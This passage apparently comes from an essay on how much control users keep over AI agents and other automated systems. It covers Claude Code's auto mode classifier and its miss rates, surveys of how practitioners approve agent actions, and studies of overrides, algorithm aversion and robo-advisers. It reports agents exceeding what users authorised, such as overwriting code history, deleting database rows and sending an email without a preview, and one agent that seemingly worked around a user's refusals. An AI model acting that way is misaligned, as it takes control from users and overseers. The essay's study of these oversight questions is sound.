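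If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Narrow standing rules still apply, but auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. So a user who had allowed every Python command still sees few prompts, but the classifier now checks those commands.

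In an early evaluation on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the full system blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. It also missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond what the user authorised, too few to estimate the true rate precisely. Those 52 came only from cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

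In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), the agent tries to overwrite the code's history, and the classifier treats the request as consent. Another person reviewing the action could make the same mistake, but the user would know what she had meant, provided she read the approval prompt. Anthropic therefore said that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

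In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. The change took effect on 14 August, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). Users with a pinned default kept it, while others who had chosen a default other than auto mode might see one prompt asking whether to switch. Enterprise customers still had to turn auto mode on themselves, though Anthropic planned to change their default too.

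Anthropic supported the decision by comparing real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

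Anthropic did not assign users to either mode at random, so those who chose auto mode may have had safer projects or more experience. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, which can distort it. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6% and 2.4%. Auto mode would look much safer even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. The comparison would be more informative if Anthropic also reported the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

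The planted-command test is better evidence for the change, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Someone who reads every prompt carefully might do better, but for most users the realistic alternative was probably quick approval or no check at all.

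On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week. The published data covers only Claude Code. Programmers can often test an agent's work and restore an earlier version of a file, whereas someone who sends an email through another app can't take it back. The new default may still suit those apps, but the coding data isn't enough to show that.

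Before the August change, Claude Code users in auto mode had chosen it. Since then, many people in auto mode may never have thought about the setting, so a rise in its use is weak evidence of how much control they want.

### How practitioners decide what to permit

The survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues helps explain what the logs don't show. Among respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee said "I stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

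Over three-quarters of participants said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. A person who approves a hundred harmless file searches without reading them may still stop at a deletion. Skimming like this can be sensible, but it depends on the prompt making dangerous actions look different from the others.

The survey also asked what made people more or less willing to grant a request, and what they would never grant.

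| Type of request or situation | Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Working in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Access with clear limits | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| An action that does not fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
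| Access to email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Full administrator access | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | Would never grant | 23.4% |

These answers suggest that many practitioners have firm limits even if they rarely refuse a prompt. They may set up their work so that the agent never reaches those limits. One interviewee doesn't use an agent for sensitive data, and another blocks certain folders and commands in advance. Both are ways of keeping control that a log of approvals would not show.

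Practitioners also monitor agents in other ways. In the survey, which allowed more than one answer, 69.2% interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary, 52.3% checked the result at the end, and 50.5% set limits beforehand. Another 40.2% sometimes let the agent run with little active monitoring, and 70.1% paid more attention when the work was important or risky. Deadlines could reduce that attention. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said he would read nothing and just test whether it ran.

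Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking but kept working. He thought it had found a way around his refusals. Someone reading the log could take the lack of further prompts to mean that he no longer objected.

All this evidence is self-reported, and the survey recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media. The 47.7% who say they read requests carefully may overestimate how carefully they read. The answers are better evidence of which habits exist than of how common they are.

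### Regret after the agent has acted

Some objections never appear in a log because the agent gives the user no chance to make them. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer-science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated the result, their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The table gives the average ratings out of 5.

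| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out because OpenClaw sent it without showing a preview. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task, though many thought the email was adequate or good. The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret," meaning the user is unhappy that the agent acted without approval, even if it did the job well.

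One student had literally told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for him to review the draft. He seems to have assumed he would see the email before it went out, as someone who asks an assistant to "write to the professor" may expect to read the draft first. A log would show an instruction and a task completed without interruption, so he would look like a satisfied user.

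Stakes alone don't seem to explain the reaction. Choosing the wrong assignment file could lower a student's grade, yet few students wanted the agent to ask first, presumably because it only identified the file and left the student to submit it. The email, by contrast, had already reached someone else, and nobody could take it back. Less dramatic actions also caused some discomfort. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them.

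The study can't show how much of the reaction came from the agent sending the email without a preview. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some students may have trusted the agent less because they disliked what it wrote. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the tasks differed in several ways. A better test would have the agent write the same email for everyone and show half of them a preview.

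### When users can do the work themselves

People who worry about irreversible actions might do them by hand whenever they can. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Delegating or Doing?*, a study of 73 students who completed 16 tasks in a website-management program. The tasks involved viewing, creating, updating and deleting records. One group worked entirely by hand, a second could choose between working by hand and asking an AI assistant, and a third was told to use the assistant as much as possible but could still work by hand.

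Students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task, the same as for viewing records and more than the 0.25 for updates, though the differences between task types were not statistically significant. Differences between students mattered much more, accounting for about half the variation in how often they used the assistant. Even in the group told to rely on it, some students used it for many tasks and others hardly at all.

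This fits Shao and colleagues' finding that the task explains little of how much automation a worker wants. It is harder to reconcile with the strong reaction to the email in OpenClaw, but the two studies measured different things. A student may be happy to have an assistant delete a record and still want to confirm the deletion. The records also belonged to the experiment, so deleting the wrong one would not have harmed the student.

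Counting messages may even hide the caution that Dizon and colleagues were looking for. A careful student might ask to see a record before telling the assistant to delete it, which takes two messages, while a careless student would need only one. To find out whether users want more control over deletions, a designer would have to read what they ask the assistant to do before deleting anything.

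## Deciding whether users keep the power to override

A passenger may want to override her agent's choice of flight because she expects to pick a better one, or because she wants to choose for herself. Economists say that control has instrumental value when it brings a better result and intrinsic value when people want it for its own sake. The distinction matters more as agents improve, because users have less to correct.

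### What people pay to keep control

To measure the intrinsic value of control, an experimenter has to observe people keeping it when they expect to lose by it. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) used a game in which a person could make a decision herself or delegate it to a partner. She stated how much effort the partner would have to promise before she would delegate. Later she put a price on lotteries with the same odds and payoffs as keeping and delegating the decision, but with no decision attached. People tended to keep the decision even when they valued the lottery that matched delegating more highly, so they were giving up value to keep the right to decide.

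Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let people bet on themselves or on a partner. A bet paid $20 if the chosen person later answered a quiz question correctly. Before learning that they would make this choice, participants looked at the questions for 15 seconds and estimated their own chances and their partner's. If a participant gave herself a 50% chance and her partner 55%, then by her own estimates a bet on herself was worth $10 and a bet on her partner $11, so betting on herself meant giving up $1 in expected winnings.

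Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of decisions, but would have done so in 56.4% if they had always followed their estimates. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of her expected earnings from the bets, a sacrifice the researchers call the control premium.

In a working paper with the same title, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) put the average premium at $0.62 to $1.19. With a $20 prize, the average participant would bet on herself even when she thought her partner was 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to be right. But the most common premium was zero. A little over a quarter of participants had a positive premium, and some would pay to avoid control.

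The 8% to 15% shows that some people will knowingly turn down a better performer. But these participants chose between keeping a whole task and giving it to another person, so the figure doesn't estimate what a passenger would pay for an override button on an AI agent.

It is not always clear whether users who override an agent's good choices are making a mistake. Owens and colleagues point out that people who lose money because they overrate their own ability are worse off, but that this is harder to say of people who spend money on control they want. When a user keeps overriding good choices, a designer can show her how her choices and the agent's have turned out. She may stop if she was overconfident, but if she continues, she may just want to make the decisions herself.

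### Control against better results

The importance of control also depends on the decision. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) ran three experiments in which about 210 people each time chose between a human expert and an algorithm. In the first, participants imagined investing part of their income. The expert and the algorithm each offered an expected return of either 3% or 21%, and each either left the final decision to the participant or invested the money automatically. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, researchers vary several features of the options at once to see which ones influence the choice.

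Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely the expert" to "definitely the algorithm". Raising the algorithm's return moved the average answer 2.4 points towards the algorithm, while giving participants the final say over its decision moved it only 0.5 points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with £1 of real money, the higher return still moved answers 2.0 points, and having the final say had no statistically significant effect.

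The result was different for dating. Participants imagined that an expert or an algorithm would pick someone for them to meet, with 75% or 95% accuracy. Higher accuracy moved their answers towards the algorithm by 1.3 points, and having the final say moved them by 1.7 points.

These comparisons depend on the ranges the researchers chose. A 21% return is seven times a 3% return, and control might have looked more important if the choice had been between 9% and 10%. The real-money experiment also used a pound that participants had just received, and people may feel differently about overriding an app that manages their savings. The contrast between the two imagined scenarios is more informative. Everyone agrees that more profit is better, but only the person going on the date can say what makes a good one. If that explains the contrast, a passenger may care more about having the final say on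 whether to miss dinner at home than on which airline to fly with.

### How small an override can be

People often avoid an algorithm once they learn it makes mistakes, even if they would make bigger ones themselves. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether letting people make limited changes to the algorithm's answers would reduce this aversion.

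In one study, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a maths test and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Most had to decide in advance whether to rely on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, compared with 76% when they could adjust every prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could completely overrule 10 of the 20.

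A second experiment, with 816 people, made the permitted adjustment smaller.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Even moving every prediction 2 percentiles in the right direction would only cut the model's average error from 17.5 to 15.5. Yet almost as many people chose the model when they could adjust it by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust it by 10. Those limited to 2 percentiles moved the model's predictions by only 1.33 on average. If they had mainly wanted to correct large errors, they should have used close to the full 2 percentiles.

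Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control but cared little about having more. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests this may be because people like to have contributed to the result. The same preference could also explain why people pay a control premium.

Participants who could adjust the model also made more accurate predictions than those who could not, because more of them used the model, which was more accurate than their unaided guesses. In a third experiment, participants who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to use an algorithm again.

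Letting a user override a small part of an agent's decision may persuade her to delegate a task that she would do worse herself. For example, a passenger might accept the agent's choice of flight more readily if she could pick the seat. But picking the seat would not help her if the agent booked a flight that landed after her meeting.

Later work supports the main finding, but gives less support to the claim that the size of the override hardly matters. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bike rentals. When participants could not change the model's predictions, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes. Average demand was 190 bikes an hour and the model's average error was about 80, so 50 bikes was a substantial adjustment, and the study doesn't show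 that a token one would also have increased use.

The same experiment tested whether explaining the model could replace control. Some participants saw charts of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected its predictions. Of these, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who saw no charts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues did not check whether people had studied the charts, so a better explanation might have a larger effect.

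Cheng and Chouldechova (2023, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*) only partly confirmed the benefit of adjustable predictions and reported difficulty reproducing earlier results, so it would be unwise to expect a jump from 32% to 76% in a real product.

### When overriding makes the result worse

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave the student-ranking task to 292 people, most of them students in Zurich. Participants chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were equally accurate. One group had to accept the chosen prediction, while the other could change it as much as they liked.

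Letting people adjust the model's predictions made them choose the model more often (73% of the time, against 66%) and feel more confident in the predictions they submitted (48 out of 100, against 41). But their predictions were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4.

Participants changed 63% of the predictions, but they couldn't tell which ones needed changing. They adjusted 60% of the predictions that were off by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of those with smaller errors. When they did adjust a badly wrong prediction, they moved it by less than they moved the others.

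Adjusting the model improved accuracy for Dietvorst and colleagues but reduced it in the Zurich study because the comparison groups differed. In the earlier study, many people without an override rejected the model and guessed, whereas in Zurich everyone without an override submitted an unadjusted prediction. An override can therefore improve accuracy by persuading people to use a good agent, but still reduce accuracy each time they use the override. Bohlen and colleagues found a similar pattern. People who could freely change the model's predictions had an average error of 100 bikes, compared with 128 for the group offered a fixed model and about 80 for the model itself.

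The Zurich participants also had no information that the model lacked, whereas users of an agent often do. A passenger may know that her meeting has moved to noon, and an override lets her act on that even if the agent is much better at comparing flights. She is less able to catch the agent's mistakes when she can judge only from what it shows her. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and found that incorrect support affected their judgements. If an agent recommends the wrong flight, its recommendation may similarly influence the person who is supposed to catch the mistake.

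### Who sets the machine's level

An override lets a user change one decision, but she may also want to control how much the agent does without her. Human-factors researchers call automation adaptable if the user sets that level and adaptive if the system changes it, for instance by taking on more work when an operator seems overloaded. An adaptable agent would book flights under $200 without asking because the passenger had told it to, while an adaptive agent might stop asking after she had approved ten such bookings.

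Adaptive automation saves the user from changing settings herself, which she may appreciate most when she is busy. But she may not notice that the level has changed, and if she thinks the agent will still ask before buying something, she has no reason to watch for purchases. Adaptable automation makes the level easier to predict, but only if she remembers to update it. An agent can partly avoid both problems by suggesting a new level and waiting for her to accept it.

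Some electricity companies pay households to let them adjust the heating or air conditioning through a smart thermostat when demand is high. Suppose a household can override these changes and does so once in twenty times. Because the household rarely uses the override, the company might underestimate how much removing it would matter. The household may have joined only because it could override the company if someone was ill on a hot afternoon. It might also dislike having a company in charge of its home, even on days when it would have chosen the same temperature.

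To learn how much users value the override, the company could offer contracts with and without it and see how much more it had to pay users to accept the one without. It could then estimate how much of the difference reflects the discomfort that the override prevents. The rest would be a premium for control. Counting how often users press the override button would not measure either amount.

### Four household robots

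*Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of controlling a household robot. The researchers described each to 21 people, who rated how much control they would feel they had on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the ratings that the researchers' statistical model predicts.

| Robot | How it works | Predicted feeling of control |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled by the user | The user steers it remotely | 3.4 |
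| Programmed by the user | It learns from her demonstrations, then acts alone; she can take over | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | It follows the manufacturer's program and may start chores unasked | 1.5 |
| Operated by a third party | A professional steers it remotely | 1.4 |

Users felt more in control of a robot they had programmed, even though it acted autonomously, than of one steered by a professional they didn't know. Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot can act autonomously without greatly reducing users' sense of control, provided they program it themselves. Among users who trusted the professional, the predicted rating of the professional's robot rose to 2.6.

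The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of programming. As described, the programmed robot also let the user take over if she was unhappy with it, while the fully autonomous robot could decide to do chores without a command. Some of the difference between 2.5 and 1.5 may come from the override, or from knowing that the robot would not start something unasked.

Participants then ranked the robots for particular tasks. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they preferred the fully autonomous robot or the one they had programmed. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medicine after surgery, most wanted to steer the robot themselves, and they ranked the fully autonomous one last. Risk influenced the rankings, but so did some people's wish to have a human involved. For feeding the dog or playing board games with an ill mother, participants again most often ranked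 steering the robot themselves first, and some preferred having a stranger in control to having a program in control.

Steering a robot does not guarantee safety, and some participants doubted they could steer one well. All 21 participants were aged 18 to 34 and recruited through a university, and they judged descriptions of robots they had not used. The researchers dropped two of the eight tasks because those tasks had confused participants. The study is useful mainly for showing that what users fear and whom they trust can change which kind of control they want.

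### Telling protection from a feeling of control

An override protects a user if she finds out about a bad choice in time, recognises that it is bad, and can still change the outcome. For example, if an agent books a flight with a 24-hour free cancellation period, a passenger who sees the booking that evening can still cancel it for free, but one who first reads the email two days later cannot, even though she may have felt just as safe when she delegated the task.

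A designer cannot tell from satisfaction ratings which of these users she has, so she has to measure results separately. The Zurich participants became more confident as their predictions got worse, and the forecasters in the earlier study liked being able to adjust by 2 percentiles about as much as by 10.

The simplest check is for a tester to press stop at different points in a trial booking and see whether the agent still buys the ticket. This will expose a button that works only between steps, or one that makes the agent appear to stop while a payment still goes through.

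The power to override may not protect users who don't notice the agent's mistakes. In Anthropic's planted-command test, people could refuse a dangerous command, but most approved it. To measure the benefit of an override, a designer can record both the agent's original choice and the user's replacement, then judge both once the outcome is known. Suppose users override 60 of 1,000 rebookings. In 20 cases they avoid a bad flight, in 30 they swap a good flight for a slightly worse one, and in 10 it makes no difference. Harmful overrides outnumber helpful ones, but if each bad flight would have cost $500 and each poor swap costs $30, users save $10,000 and lose $900.

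Such records miss the bad choices that users accepted, so the designer should also judge a random sample of bookings that nobody changed. A randomised trial can measure the override's overall effect, including whether it leads more people to use the agent. One group gets the agent with an override, another gets it without, and the designer compares their results as well as their ratings. Such a trial is suitable only for low-stakes tasks or simulations, since nobody should lose the power to stop a large payment for the sake of an experiment.

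An override that improves users' ratings but not results may still be worth keeping. Letting a passenger choose her seat, for example, has little downside, and she may enjoy it. But the developer shouldn't count the override as a safeguard or use it to justify letting the agent take bigger risks. An override button that does nothing would be worse, because the passenger might rely on it.

Even an override that makes results worse on average may be worth keeping. The passenger is paying for the flight and has to live with the choice. If she wants to replace a good flight with one that arrives later and costs $60 more, the agent can point out both drawbacks and then book it.

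## Choosing whether the agent proposes or acts first

A passenger can keep the final say over her new flight whether the agent proposes a seat and waits for her approval or books one and lets her overrule it. The choice between these, which is roughly the choice between levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, matters most when she doesn't respond.

Investing and saving apps use both designs, and researchers have studied them with money at stake. Many of these apps include a robo-adviser, a program that recommends a mix of investments based on an investor's goals and attitude to risk. Some robo-advisers leave the investor to act on the recommendation, and others carry it out automatically. They usually also help with rebalancing, which means buying and selling to return the mix to its target after prices move.

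### Separating advice from inertia

Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, ran a ten-week investment experiment with 742 people in the UK. Each started with £50 of experimental money, and the researchers paid 100 of them, chosen at random, the final value of their portfolios. One group invested without help. A second group received a recommendation every week but had to enter it themselves. In the third group, the recommendation took effect each week unless the investor chose something else.

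The design separates the effect of advice from the effect of inertia, people's tendency to leave things as they are. The first two groups differed only in whether they got advice. The second and third got the same advice and had the same right to ignore it, so any difference between them comes from what happened when an investor did nothing.

Investing well in this market took regular attention. A cash-like asset lost 10% of its value every week. A risky asset had a one-in-three chance of paying 2.8 times the stake and otherwise lost 90%. An investor with £20 in cash and £30 in the risky asset would have £18 and £3 after a bad week, so the risky share of her portfolio would fall from 60% to 14% unless she rebalanced. From the fourth week, investors could also buy a second risky asset, which paid off in a different third of cases, and reduce their risk by holding equal amounts of both. In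 the last four weeks, the researchers added an asset that looked attractive but always paid less than a certain mix of the other three.

| | No advice | Advice only | Carried out by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors holding only cash in the final week | 38.7% | 25.2% | 0.4% |
| How often investors' portfolios moved in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| How often investors split risk correctly between the two risky assets | 22% | 48% | 95% |
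| Share of money in the trap asset | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Average loss from not holding the best portfolio | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

The last row is the study's measure of welfare. Before the experiment, each participant had chosen one of five lotteries, which gave the researchers an estimate of her attitude to risk. They used it to calculate each portfolio's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that she should value as highly as the risky portfolio. Certainty equivalents per pound multiply from week to week, so the loss over the whole experiment is:

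Loss = £50 × (product of the ten best possible weekly values − product of the ten actual weekly values)

Advice alone reduced the average loss by £4.63, and carrying out that advice by default reduced it by another £2.82. The total gain of about £7.45 is 15% of the original £50. Roughly three-fifths of the gain came from the advice and the rest from carrying it out by default.

The algorithm's recommendation was the best portfolio by construction, so the remaining £2.55 loss in the third group came from overrides. Some overrides were plain mistakes. One participant emailed the researchers that the trap asset was "clearly the most attractive of the choices" and that the participant would overrule the algorithm from then on. But an investor would also appear to have lost money if she overrode the algorithm because a single lottery question gave a wrong measure of her attitude to risk.

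The welfare figures are a better guide to the default's effect than the cash figures, which overstate it. The algorithm never recommended holding only cash, so investors in the third group had to override it to do that. But from the fourth week on, it advised the most cautious investors to keep 93% in cash, and for them there was little difference between following the advice and holding only cash.

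Investors stayed engaged when the algorithm acted by default. In the final week, 56% of this group visited the platform, compared with 42% of those who only got advice and 36% of those who got none. About two-thirds of the group's engagement consisted of checking the portfolio or confirming the algorithm's choice, although a click doesn't show how carefully someone checked.

The researchers described the experiment to 1,000 people and told each which kind of help, if any, they would get. About 80% of each group signed up, so the promise of a robo-adviser made no difference to how many joined. This is weak evidence of which kind of agent users would pick, because people were deciding whether to join a study that might pay them, and nobody chose between an agent that proposes and one that acts first. The sign-up rates might mean that people don't mind an algorithm acting first if they can overrule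 it.

### Alerts that investors could ignore

*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024), a study of employees in French workplace savings plans from 2016 to 2021, suggests that waiting for the user's approval can have very little downside. In August 2017 the company managing the plans introduced a robo-adviser that proposed a mix of funds and, if the employee accepted, moved her money into them. It then emailed her whenever her portfolio drifted too far from the target. She could log in and accept a proposed correction, which the robo-adviser carried out, or ignore the alert.

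Investors rebalanced after about 44% of alerts. In months when they rebalanced, they followed the robo-adviser's suggestion about 85% of the time. During the market downturns of late 2018 and early 2020, the average investor had a 22.5% chance of rebalancing after an alert, compared with 48% at other times.

Bianchi and Brière then simulated what the same investors would have earned if the robo-adviser had made every correction as soon as it sent the alert. From September 2017 to June 2021, their average cumulative return would have been 12.85%, slightly more than the 12.61% they actually earned. Investors who had considered the service but turned it down earned 7.03%, even though their portfolios were already close to what it recommended. Investors weren't randomly assigned to the service, so this larger gap may partly reflect differences between those who subscribed and those who didn't.

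Keeping control cost investors little on average, but the effect varied widely. Automatic rebalancing would have added about 2.9 percentage points a year for someone among the 5% who lost most by keeping control, and taken away about 1.3 points for someone among the 5% who gained most. Age, sex and wealth explained little of this variation.

The simulation also assumes that investors would have stayed with a robo-adviser that traded without asking, but someone who ignored an alert to buy shares in a falling market might have cancelled the service if it had bought them anyway. It compares only returns, although rebalancing is also meant to keep risk at the level the investor chose. An investor who ignores alerts can earn the same return while taking more risk than she wanted.

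In the Toulouse School of Economics interview *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), Bianchi argues for keeping investors involved, partly because alerts may teach them to manage their money. Subscribers logged in more often after they joined, but he says five years of data can't show whether they gained any lasting skill.

### Why the results differ

The difference most likely arose because doing nothing had different results for the two sets of investors. A French subscriber who ignored every alert still held the portfolio that the robo-adviser had set up when she joined. In the UK experiment, investors who only got advice started with all their money in cash and stayed there until they entered a different allocation. So the French service needed only one approval to do much of its work, and the alerts dealt only with what had changed since.

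Delay also cost investors less money in France. Subscribers received an alert in only 8.6% of months, and a diversified fund rarely moves as far in a month as the experiment's risky assets could in a week. Following the advice took less effort too, because investors could accept a correction and let the robo-adviser make the trades.

The French investors had also chosen the service. Of about 190,000 employees who had started signing up by November 2018, fewer than 15,000 subscribed. People interested enough to subscribe to a robo-adviser are probably more willing to act on its alerts than people who get one by chance.

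Neither study varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear how much each matters. Repeating the UK experiment with a button that let the advice-only group accept the whole recommendation at once would be a useful test. If their losses fell close to £2.55, most of the benefit of acting first would have come from saving effort, and an agent could offer that benefit while still asking for approval before it acts.

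Research on pensions shows that people are slow to join a plan when they have to sign up themselves. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* includes a chart of workers whose employer did not yet enrol them automatically. About 25% were in the retirement plan after one month and 80% after 20 months. Many of the late joiners may have been willing to join much earlier.

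But the effect of a default can shrink over time. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine US workplace retirement plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Automatic increases in the contribution rate added 0.3%, and only 40% of the employees due for an increase let the first one happen. *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, from the Center for Retirement Research, reports that at some firms the estimated effect of adding automatic increases fell from 1.8% of income to 0.3% once the researchers used employees' actual behaviour. Employees opted out, changed jobs and withdrew their savings, and a ten-week experiment would miss most of this.

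### Choices inside an automatic service

An app can also act first on instructions that the user wrote. Gargano and Rossi (2025), in *Set it and Forget it*, studied an Italian savings app whose users could create rules for automatic deposits into investment funds, such as on a fixed day each month or whenever their football team won. Of all users, 41% created such a rule. To test whether the rules increased saving, the researchers promoted them in notifications to a randomly chosen group of new users. The notifications roughly doubled adoption from 15.4%, and the users who adopted rules because of them deposited more without withdrawing much more.

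Automatic deposits also stopped people from chasing recent gains. When users deposited by hand, they put in more after a fund had done well, and they earned about 1.5 percentage points less per year than the funds did. The gap disappeared for users who automated all their deposits, though these users chose automation and may already have been more disciplined.

Yet users often set up rules after strong returns and suspended them when markets fell. Similarly, in the other two studies, French investors ignored more alerts in downturns, and participants in the UK experiment's third group strayed further from the algorithm's portfolio after a week in which every risky asset had lost money. Designers should therefore expect more overrides after bad results, including results that were only bad luck. Some of these users will have learned that they dislike risk more than they thought, so the agent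 still has to obey them, but it can ask whether they want to change their long-term target or only pause.

Offering more choices can increase the use of an automatic service. *Optimal mindlessness*, a randomised trial with 825 customers of an Estonian bank, tested this with a service that automatically invested small sums. Every week, customers received an email offering to double or quadruple what the service had invested for them that week. If it had invested nothing, they could choose an amount themselves. Customers took up an offer in 16.4% of emails, and the option to multiply their investments raised the average amount invested by between 20% and 36%.

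The trial shows that a service can run automatically and still give people something to decide, and the customers' comments were positive. It is weaker evidence that they valued the choice itself, because the weekly emails also reminded them to invest and only offered to increase the amount. An email that also offered to halve the week's investment would show more clearly what customers wanted. Responses also declined over the 12 weeks, so users may tire of optional decisions as they do of approval prompts.

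### Whether an override attracts users

Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, examined whether letting users override an algorithm attracts enough of them to make up for the good decisions they overrule. Their 409 participants, mostly students in Pisa, traded three imaginary stocks up to three times a day. They traded alone for one week and with an algorithm for another, then chose how to trade in the third. The algorithm was either active, following the best strategy for this market, or passive, never buying or selling. Only some participants could override its decisions.

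Only 36.7% chose to use the algorithm in the third week. Among people who had used the active algorithm the week before, 50.0% kept it if they could override it and 41.2% if they could not. Among those who had used it two weeks before, 37.8% chose it whether or not they could override it. Being able to override the algorithm had a much smaller effect here than in the forecasting experiments, where letting people adjust a model's predictions more than doubled its use.

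Being able to override the algorithm also made people trade worse. Gaudeul and Giannetti scored each person's trades from −1, for always doing the opposite of the best strategy, to 1, for always following it. In the first week, people trading alone scored 0.02 on average. Those with the active algorithm scored 0.55 if they could not override it and 0.32 if they could, so overriding lost a little under half of the improvement. People overrode 21.9% of the active algorithm's decisions but only 12.0% of the passive one's, although the passive one had more room for improvement.

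If people who adopted the active algorithm went on to score as well as its first-week users, and everyone else scored 0.02, the average score among everyone offered the algorithm would be about 0.17 with an override and 0.24 without one. This rough estimate uses the higher adoption rates, 50.0% with an override and 41.2% without. On these assumptions, the extra users in this market did not make up for the worse trades. With a larger effect on adoption, as in the forecasting experiments, the override would produce the higher average score.

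When asked for their main reason, 40% of those who turned the algorithm down said they liked to keep control, and 18% said trading was fun. An override may not satisfy either group, because they want to make the trades themselves. Another 25% thought the algorithm made their results worse. They had little evidence to judge by, since even the best strategy was right only about 55% of the time. People whose own trades had happened to do well were less likely to adopt the algorithm, whether or not they had traded sensibly.

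### A human adviser with the final say

Someone other than the user can check a system's proposal. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 130 customers at a large German savings bank to decide whether to invest in each of ten personal loans, with €100 to spend on each. Customers decided once on their own and again after receiving advice. Some received advice from an AI system, and others from a banker who had seen the AI's risk assessment and had the final say over the advice.

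Customers were more willing to follow the banker. For the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, 79% of final decisions matched it when it came from the banker and the AI, compared with 68% when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences in the advice and between customers, and it was larger for the riskier loans.

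Both sources were right about seven of the ten loans, so the banker's involvement did not make the advice better. A third group of customers received the same advice as the second group but believed the banker had worked without AI. They followed it about as often as the second group did. In a later online experiment, the researchers traced the effect mainly to emotional trust, meaning people felt more comfortable relying on advice that involved a person.

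This trust helped the bank's customers earn more because the advice was mostly sound, but the researchers warn that it could hurt customers if the AI were unreliable. A designer who has a person review an agent's proposals should therefore measure how many bad ones the reviewer stops. If the reviewer stops none, a label such as "checked by our travel team" might only make a passenger less likely to notice that the flight lands after her meeting.

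### When an agent should act first

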